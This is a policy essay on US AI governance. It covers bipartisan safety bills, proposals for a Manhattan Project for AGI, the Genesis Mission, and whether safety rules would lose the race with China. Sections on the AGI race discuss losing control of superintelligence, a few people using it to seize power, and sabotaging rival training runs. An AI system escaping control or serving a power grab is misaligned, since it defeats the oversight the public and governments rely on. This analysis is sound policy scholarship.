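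Even so, the bill stalled, and the White House's AI adviser criticised it. In June its Republican champions, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, said their chip bills had broad bipartisan support but conceded that neither had become law (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Meanwhile, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. The dispute was mostly between Congress and the president, who both wanted America to stay ahead of China but disagreed about whether to sell it the chips.

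The agreement on safety rules is newer and less tested. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's conference audience that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Three Republicans and three Democrats, including the two sponsors, backed the June draft.

The draft's supporters did not all have the same reasons. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Erin Houchin says that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China, while Trahan stresses threats to safety and to workers. Most successful bills depend on people voting for the same text for different reasons. But a coalition like this is easier to break up, because a change that doesn't matter to one member may remove another's whole reason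 for joining.

The compromise on pre-empting state AI laws lasted less than six months. The House Democrats' AI commission had said the draft fell short, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might proceed without him. Six days after the outline appeared, Broadband Breakfast published *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), in which Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the issue, said that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in the new Congress instead of accepting concessions negotiated in the old one.

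The parts about audits and incident reporting did better. Trahan's outline keeps and strengthens them, and OpenAI's blueprint includes them in some form. Khan calls incident reporting the area of broadest agreement among the documents she compared.

OpenAI finds a "meaningful consensus" in the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats control all three states, so those laws are better evidence of agreement between Democrats and AI companies than of agreement between the parties. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah is stronger evidence of bipartisan agreement, because he is a Republican and the bill would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, as the California law does. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

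Each party is also divided. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) notes that social conservatives and defenders of states' rights helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. It attributes the wider conservative hostility to AI regulation to a reaction against "safetyism" under Biden, which it connects to anger about the pandemic. A Republican might accept an auditing rule presented as protection for families but reject the same rule if it were presented as a revival of Biden's policy.

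In November more than two dozen of the House's 435 members, from both parties, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess AI accidents quickly. The caucus is a useful start, but at the December debate that Keith covered, neither Fiefia nor the civil liberties lawyer Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### What public opinion adds

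The poll that Wiblin cites is good evidence that people in both parties want some AI safety rules. But it doesn't show whether they want a federal law to override their own state's, or who they think should carry out the audits. The exit poll on AI and data centres is even less helpful because it measures how much the issue mattered to voters. A voter who wanted a data centre for the jobs could give the same answer as one who wanted to stop it.

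Support can also shrink once the parties take sides. Few voters have studied how AI models are audited, and many will judge a proposal partly by who supports it. Political scientists call this information a party cue, and researchers can measure its effect with an experiment. Suppose they describe an audit bill to 1,000 Republican voters and tell a randomly chosen 500 of them that Democratic leaders support it. If 55% of those 500 approve of the bill, compared with 75% of the rest, the cue has lowered support by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points either way. An ordinary opinion poll would have reported the 75%, but a sponsor facing an election should care more about the 55%.

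Researchers can test a security message in the same way, by telling one group that the bill prevents accidents and another that it helps China to catch up. For the argument about unity, the average drop in support matters less than how it differs between the parties. If support fell by ten points in both parties, the China message would weaken support for the bill without making it a partisan issue. If it fell by twenty points among Republicans and not at all among Democrats, the message would have split a coalition that the original poll showed to be intact. A single poll question about safety and speed can't distinguish these cases.

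### Agreeing on a goal, a procedure or a rule

Politicians who say they agree on an issue, such as the reporting of AI accidents, may mean that they want the same result, accept the same way of deciding, or accept a specific duty.

| What the parties agree on | Example | What they can still fight about |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The government should learn about serious AI accidents | Almost everything, including whether to pass a law |
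| A procedure | An official defines a serious accident after public consultation, and courts can review the definition | The definition, and who gets the job |
| A rule | A developer must report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days | Enforcement, and whether to keep the rule |

Goals survive changes of government most easily, largely because they don't require anyone to take a particular action. Both parties can promise American leadership in AI for another twenty years, even if one president allows chip sales to China and the next bans them.

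Rules are more useful but become outdated sooner. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by letting a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

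Procedures seem the best candidates for a lasting agreement that still has practical effects. A party that loses a decision today can expect to run the same procedure after a later election, so it has a reason to keep it. The history of CAISI, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, offers some support. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute and renamed it, even though Congress had never authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. One office is weak evidence, and the removal of "safety" from its name suggests how easily a new government can keep an institution and change its purpose. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not guarantee the $100 million a year that the June draft authorises, because Congress would still have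 to appropriate the money.

A procedure can also conceal a disagreement. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as one at which the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If she simply multiplies, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. A colleague who puts the chance at 3% gets $300 billion and fails it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such small probabilities, so legislators who are worried about AI and legislators who are not can both vote to let assessors apply this definition, without settling how much risk is acceptable, because each side expects the assessors to share its view.

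Even a good statute may not bind a president who has other powers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that the administration has already used its export authority as a "kill switch" in a case involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and would ignore a new framework if Congress left that authority unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. An official who cited a different reason, such as export control, might still get around that limit.

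### Whether agreement produces good policy

Parties agree most easily where neither side's supporters have much to lose. Restrictions on chip sales mostly hurt Nvidia and its Chinese customers. A rule about AI and hiring would set employers against workers and civil rights groups, who have allies in different parties. A programme limited to points of agreement would therefore tend to cover China heavily and jobs or discrimination very little. Khan finds a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which defines safety in terms of catastrophic dangers and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. She thinks this focus is defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, and also convenient for OpenAI, whose everyday costs come from rules about the harms it leaves out.

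Supporters of a narrow bill can reply that it doesn't have to solve everything. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws, rules about how people use AI, and laws that protect minors, so legislators could keep debating employment and discrimination in the ordinary way. The eleven bills that came out of the June draft also show some agreement on subjects well beyond China, such as research and education.

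This reply is convincing as long as the narrow bill doesn't prevent anyone else from doing more. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, as rejecting "any attempt to tie the hands of states" that want to protect workers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Trahan's floor would answer much of their objection, since a modest federal rule does less damage if states can improve on it. But companies wouldn't get the single national standard that Schruers wants for them.

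The suspicion that agreement favours the largest companies has some basis. Kern says that OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, so a federal law modelled on them would meet less resistance. Dossier calls Ball and Buchanan's audit proposal regulatory capture, meaning that the companies would end up controlling their regulator. Khan argues more precisely that audits and tests can burden a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. He adds that if the big developers supply the benchmarks, they influence what counts as dangerous, which makes even a neutral statute "in effect, an industry regime".

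The FRONTIER Act addresses the complaint about start-ups fairly well. A company with $20 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents, but would not need an auditor. But the same revenue test would also exempt a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and not yet sold anything.

The bill does less to limit the industry's influence over the tests. It requires a yearly report on whether the outside assessors are independent of the industry. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, which might be quicker and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, defends the June draft and makes the opposite case. It says the best independent testing now comes from a few small groups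 that depend on whatever access companies grant them, and that licensing would bring in money and talent. Both approaches could be used for a while, with government staff testing the first models as private assessors gain experience.

Who reaches an agreement also matters. Thirteen of the Atlantic Council commission's 19 members work for technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and none represents a trade union. The Council says that donors don't control its conclusions. But a group can balance Republicans and Democrats and still leave out most of the people who would bear the burdens of its proposals. The commission recommends, for example, reforming permits and expanding every kind of power generation to supply AI. Residents of towns that have voted to restrict data centres are unlikely to see this as common ground.

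A defender of consensus could answer that towns can't each decide the country's energy supply, and that elected members of Congress represent the towns' residents too. That is a reason to let Congress settle the question after hearing from those residents, but not to treat it as settled because the parties' leaders agree that America should lead in AI. Congress has yet to decide whether technology companies or other electricity customers, including households, will pay for the infrastructure. Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, has gone much further than either party's leaders by proposing federal charters that large AI companies would have to renew every ten years.

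## The argument for a government-led programme on the model of the Manhattan Project

Some people who worry about China want the government to go further than Jayapal's charters by funding frontier AI and directing its development, as it did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

### What the proposals would build

The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. All 12 commissioners approved the report. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive field and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent accountant, lawyer and chemist might meet the first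 standard, but the second is close to superintelligence. The programme's managers would have to choose one to know when they had finished.

The commission wants Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wants the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill the programme's orders before any others. If a factory could make 10,000 AI chips a month and had orders for 6,000 from the programme and 8,000 from a cloud company, the programme would get all its chips and the cloud company would get half of what it ordered. But the rating binds only companies under American jurisdiction, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

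The commissioners did not work out who would control the result. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, without waiting for intelligence agencies to confirm it. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist complained that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Kuiken's advice is reasonable as a precaution, but no report about China's actual progress could count against it.

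Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a much bigger programme in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the leading AI companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies could develop civilian ones once the danger had passed.

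Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, and he expects the programme to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He then argues that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should start early. That follows only if the forecast is right, and opponents of the programme are trying to stop it from coming true.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump's order of 24 November, set up a federal AI programme and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary runs the Genesis Mission, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. The order directs the Energy Department to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one platform. The department also had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and try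 to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The order doesn't mention AGI or give the government control of any AI company, and the mission can spend only what Congress appropriates.

### What Genesis did in its first year

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads Genesis, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quotes him as saying that the mission had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The department awarded the $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. They include a computer simulation of a fusion device and a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements,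 according to Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The article also reports less support in Congress, where both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil also has to reassure other scientists, and in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) he disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

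These sums are small beside the programmes that Trump's officials invoke. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year. That would be about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, it would be a twentieth of that. Genesis is a large science programme that uses AI, so its results will be weak evidence of whether the government could build AGI, but its budget troubles suggest that Congress won't readily pay for something twenty times as big.

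### Would AI decide a war?

The case for a government programme to build AGI or superintelligence has five premises:

1. The most advanced AI will be militarily decisive.
2. Private companies cannot keep it secure.
3. The government can.
4. The country that gets there first can keep its lead.
5. Rivals will not stop it on the way.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He expects superintelligence to produce superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before they launch.

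An advantage over a nuclear-armed country must be nearly total to be decisive. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that can reach American cities, and AI helps the United States disable 95% of them in a surprise attack. Fifteen would remain, and few presidents would accept the loss of 15 cities. AI could therefore give one side a huge advantage in a conventional war without giving it the decisive advantage that the premise requires.

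*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* also questions the premise, suggesting that AGI may be less like a bomb and more like an input to thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools and infrastructure. As with most military technology today, the government could then keep a particular weapon secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies its AI. On this view, AI might still transform war, but the government could buy what it needs from companies.

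### Can the government keep the secret?

The premise about private companies' security has the most support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. But Aschenbrenner's more modest claim, that no start-up can resist the full effort of a major intelligence service, is plausible.

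He would add strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres. These measures would help, but the wartime project had most of them and the Soviet Union still obtained the bomb's design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports deeper government involvement but warns that a national project would not be easy to secure.

Weak security at AI companies is a reason for the government to protect them, which is a smaller step than running them. Congress could require the companies to meet a security standard, and intelligence agencies could help test their defences. Aschenbrenner doubts that this would be enough against a determined China, but most of the measures he lists are things that guards and inspectors could do at a private company.

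The fourth premise requires more than building superintelligence first. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. To keep a lead in AI, the United States would have to persuade or force its rivals to give up their programmes. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they stayed out of the race, and would enforce the arrangement if necessary. The size of American companies' lead over China is also disputed.

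### What rivals might do

The Manhattan Project's enemies could not reach its laboratories, but Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an AI programme would be vulnerable to sabotage. If a country saw a rival close to building an AI that could dominate it, it would have every reason to sabotage the attempt. It could begin by spying, go on to spoil a training run with a cyberattack, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres, which are large and hard to hide. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it can keep the peace if each side knows that a bid for dominance, such as an American crash programme, will provoke an attack.

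One reply is that sabotage has to come at the right time. A rival would need to know which training run mattered, and an advance in algorithms might happen inside an ordinary-looking data centre. An attack might also only delay the programme, which could keep copies of its weights elsewhere. A rival that bombed an American data centre would risk war with a nuclear power.

The nuclear record partly supports this reply. American and later Soviet officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but neither country did. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iran later lost centrifuges to a computer worm. Great powers therefore seem more likely to use covert sabotage than missiles against each other. Sabotage would still undermine the fifth premise, since a programme whose training runs keep failing loses the advantage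 it was supposed to secure.

Aschenbrenner expects attacks too, and sees them as a reason for the government to take charge, since a company can't defend its buildings against a foreign military. China would also have a reason to sabotage a private American company on the verge of superintelligence. The risk of sabotage is therefore an argument against any open race for dominance, whoever runs it, though a state programme has the particular disadvantage that its purpose is public.

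### Katzke and Futerman's trap

In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race would defeat its own purpose, a problem they call the "Manhattan Trap". Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence will overpower every other military force. If so, they argue, China would see the American programme as a threat to its existence and might attack. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be catastrophic, and racing leaves its makers less time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower American institutions as easily as foreign ones. Rejecting the assumption removes the grounds for expecting all three dangers, but also removes the main reason to race.

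Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If racing is more dangerous than this, and both numbers in the bottom row fall by one, racing is worth 1 + *p* and holding back is better when *p* is above one-third. The worse a race would be, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that countries don't need perfect verification.

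Aschenbrenner would probably put a 5 where the table has a 3, because he thinks a clear American lead would be safest. With that payoff, the United States should race regardless of what China does. So the two sides disagree mainly about what happens after one country wins, especially whether the winner could control its AI.

The commission has little to offer on the risk of losing control of AGI. When Axios asked about it, Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, though he agreed that there were risks to confront. His preference is no help if neither government can control the system. Aschenbrenner has a better answer. He argues that competing companies can't easily stop, whereas a single programme with a comfortable lead could delay a training run for three months to check that the system was safe. But in his own example, the officials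 considering such a delay learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Merging the companies would end the domestic race, but the international race would still create the same pressure to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman's alternative also has a weak point. They propose that the United States and China monitor each other's energy use and infrastructure, with outside auditors and controls built into chips. They think its size would make a superintelligence project easy to distinguish from normal AI development. But companies now plan enormous data centres for ordinary commercial services, so inspectors would probably need to know what the chips were doing, and both governments would resist giving them that information.

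### Who would control the programme

Both sides in this dispute fear that a few people could use superintelligence to seize power. Aschenbrenner worries most about company bosses, who he thinks could plausibly overthrow the government. He would put superintelligence under the same chain of command as the armed forces. He points out that the American military could already take over the country, but that laws, courts, and generals who would refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries.

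Katzke and Futerman doubt that these checks would survive. They ask how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled something stronger than any army, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. Secrecy would make oversight harder, since the public might not learn of the programme's capabilities until the programme had used them.

Aschenbrenner's own reasoning supports their case. He notes that a company boss could stage a coup without any employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true inside a government programme. A general's refusal matters because a president needs generals, but a president who could give the orders to AI systems would need fewer generals. Senate confirmation, which Aschenbrenner recommends, screens officials before they take office but can't stop them afterwards.

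Leaving superintelligence with private companies is also dangerous, since an unelected chief executive answers to fewer people than a president does. But there are other choices. Congress could require several institutions to approve any major use of the system, or keep more than one developer in business so that no single group controlled everything. Either measure would give up some of the speed and secrecy that make people want a Manhattan Project.

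### How well the history fits

Kuiken defends the comparison by noting that the Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on contracts with industry, but this leaves out most of what made them work. The table also includes Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 COVID-19 vaccine programme.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secret from the public and most of Congress | Mostly public | Public, apart from some contract terms | Mostly public |
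| Ownership | The government owned the plants and the bombs | The government owned the spacecraft | Companies owned the vaccines and sold doses | Project teams usually own their inventions |
| End product | An atomic bomb | A return trip to the moon | An authorised vaccine | Faster research in many fields |
| Other customers | None | None for the moon landing | Foreign governments and, later, private buyers | Companies and researchers |
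| Political consent | Wartime powers and hidden budgets | Open yearly votes | Emergency money in a pandemic | An executive order and disputed budgets |

Secrecy would be harder now than in 1942, when physicists were working on something that nobody had yet built or sold. AI companies have published much of their research and sell their models to the public. Genesis will go further by publicly releasing the weights of its first large model, Genesis-Science-1, as Bennet (2026) reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*.

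In the 1940s the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the government owned everything the plant made. AI companies have investors who expect a return, so the government would have to buy the companies out, force them to take part or let them profit. Aschenbrenner accepts that his version would give private companies a larger role than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction.

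A defined product also made the wartime project easier to manage. When the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone present knew that it had worked. Nobody has an equally clear test for AGI, and without one, a programme's leaders could declare success too early or continue the work indefinitely.

The greatest difference from the Manhattan Project is probably that AI already has a civilian market. Aschenbrenner replies that the military often develops a technology first, as when Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. But airlines were not yet flying the 707 when the air force ordered its bombers, whereas businesses already depend on frontier AI. A programme that took over AI companies' best researchers and chips would disrupt services that people use every day.

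Finally, Americans accepted the Manhattan Project's secrecy and cost as part of a war that Congress had declared. The project's founders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued, and the United States used its bombs on Japan. Officials who start a programme to beat one rival may find other reasons to finish it. After the war, Americans still had to fight over whether civilians or the army would control atomic energy.

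### Apollo, vaccines and a shared programme

Apollo is a better model for anyone who wants a national project that the public can watch. Congress voted on its funding each year and began cutting it before the first landing, and the programme still met its goal in 1969. It shows that a peacetime democracy can complete a huge project without hiding it. However, Apollo's goal was harmless in itself, so a public race to the moon gave the Soviet Union a reason to try harder but no reason to attack the launch site.

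Operation Warp Speed left the companies in charge. The government paid several of them to develop vaccines at the same time and promised to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer, for example, would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if regulators authorised its vaccine. The same method could suit parts of AI. The government might promise $500 million for a system that finds and repairs security flaws in hospital software, and pay when the system passes an independent test. It would get a useful defence without owning a laboratory or starting a race to AGI. The method works only if someone can write the test, so it suits narrow tools much better than general intelligence.

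Other countries could also build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with considerable AI talent and computing of their own. It cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The paper argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them or have its data taken, while one that avoids them will fall behind. American officials' reported use of export powers against Anthropic's models makes the risk of losing access more credible.

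The bridge powers would share the cost of training, which doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and its computing cluster $20.6 billion, which several rich countries could afford together. But by the researchers' count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 advanced Nvidia chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The researchers hope that clever methods and planned European data centres will narrow the gap.

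They also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return, though strict security vetting in an American programme might make some of them reconsider.

A programme shared by several governments would make it harder for one leader to seize control of the AI, because the other governments would have to agree. It might also add another competitor to the race and slow down urgent decisions, including decisions to stop. The precedents of CERN, which publishes its results, and Airbus, which sells aeroplanes, don't settle this because neither has had to decide which member may use a weapon.

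Aschenbrenner would bring allies into an American programme. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Three years later Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. Allied governments that remember this may want a programme of their own, even if Washington offers them a place in the American one.

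## The argument that safety rules would lose the race with China

Most American politicians who talk about a race with China expect private companies to run it and want the government to stop slowing them down, rather than launch a Manhattan Project. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with "European-style regulations". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden's order on AI safety had "hamstrung" American companies and that Biden hadn't asked whether China would do the same. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both men and calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", which he defines as the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight.

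### The argument at its strongest

Few careful people would defend the word "any" in that definition. A stronger version of the argument is that Congress can make rules for American companies but not for Chinese ones. If a rule makes American AI safer but lets a less careful Chinese developer finish first, the world still gets the more dangerous system, and the Chinese government controls it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". He was objecting to a pause, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that delays American developers long enough.

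An example with invented numbers shows which assumptions the argument depends on. Suppose that either the United States or China will build superintelligence first, and that Congress is considering a rule requiring American developers to test their models.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that America finishes first | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that an American system causes a disaster | 10% | 6% |
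| Chance that a Chinese system causes a disaster | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a disaster | 12% | 10.2% |
| Overall chance of a safe American win | 72% | 65.8% |
| Overall chance of a safe Chinese win | 16% | 24% |

The rule makes a disaster less likely, but it also makes a safe Chinese win more likely and a safe American win less likely. If a safe American win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the rule is worth having only if a safe Chinese win is worth more than about 0.78. A senator who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as a disaster can therefore accept that the rule reduces the risk of disaster and still vote against it.

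If the rule instead lowered America's chance of finishing first by only three percentage points, to 77%, the chance of a safe American win would rise slightly, to 72.4%. The rule would then be worth having even for someone who thinks a safe Chinese win would be as bad as a disaster. Whether a rule is worth having therefore depends largely on how long it delays American developers and how much danger it removes, which slogans about winning leave out.

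Abiri finds three assumptions in the argument: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that reaching the frontier first with few rules makes a country safer overall. He thinks they are all false.

### How long a lead lasts

There are reasons to expect an American lead to last. Few companies can afford the data centres that frontier models need, and OpenAI estimated that a very large one could cost $100 billion. The United States restricts exports of the best chips. Customers who have built a model into their software find it expensive to switch.

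Abiri answers with measurements from Stanford University's AI Index, including ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In January 2024 the best American model's rating was 9.3% above the best Chinese model's, and by February 2025 the difference was 1.7%. The top ratings were then close to 1,400, so 1.7% is about 24 points, which on the site's scale means voters would prefer the American model about 53 times in 100. During 2024 the gap also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

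These figures are weaker evidence than they look. When both countries' models answer nearly every question on an old test correctly, the test can't show a difference that a harder one would reveal. Votes on chatbot answers don't measure how well a model finds software flaws, which would matter more in a war. The figures also stop in February 2025. Developers in both countries have released several generations of models since, so the figures can't show how wide the gap is in late 2026.

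They do show that a large measured lead can shrink within about a year, even when the leader has far more resources. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

This is partly because imitation gets cheaper. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model with a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. Abiri notes that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Knowledge also spreads when companies publish their models, researchers change jobs or spies steal secrets.

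He is less persuasive on export controls. He cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among the affected firms, but he doesn't say which countries they came from. If they were mostly Western sellers, the study would be weak evidence about whether the controls held back Chinese buyers.

The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead might be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the usual case for an American race assumes that AI could provide one. If an AI could rapidly design better versions of itself, the leader might need only six months, and how quickly Chinese companies caught up with American chatbots would be a poor guide to whether they could do so again. Abiri concedes that giving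 up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, and compares this with America's failure to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. But it makes an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive. Nobody has observed such an advantage, so past data can't show how likely one is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should care much less about a few months' delay from safety rules than someone who puts it at 80%.

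### How much rules slow developers

Abiri argues that well-designed rules cause little delay and can even speed up innovation. Much of his evidence comes from other industries, and some of it doesn't support his argument. He points out that the median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after a 1992 law and later reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines. This is good evidence that a regulator works faster when it is well funded. But it doesn't show that reviewing drugs gets them to patients sooner, and ten months would be a long time in an industry where he thinks leads last for months.

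He also cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. According to one account, companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, while a journal article puts the increase in funding at 15%. The 6.6 figure is hard to interpret because the regulator chooses who takes part, and promising companies would probably have attracted more money anyway. IBM's claim that better records cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58% concerns paperwork, not tests for dangerous abilities. Abiri's early evidence about AI rules includes a survey of investors who want regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

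He also includes evidence on the other side. American banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. His more modest conclusion that a rule's design matters more than whether there is one is easier to accept than his claim that safety and speed don't really conflict.

How much a safety rule delays frontier AI depends on what it requires and when. Suppose a company releases a new model every ten months and the law requires a 30-day outside test. If the assessors work alongside the company's own testers, the release may not slip. If they can start only when the company has finished, it slips by a month. Even then, the company's researchers can keep using the model internally and begin training the next one, so a rule about release mainly delays customers' access and the company's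 revenue. The race argument is much stronger against a ban on training, which delays the research itself, than against a duty to publish a risk plan.

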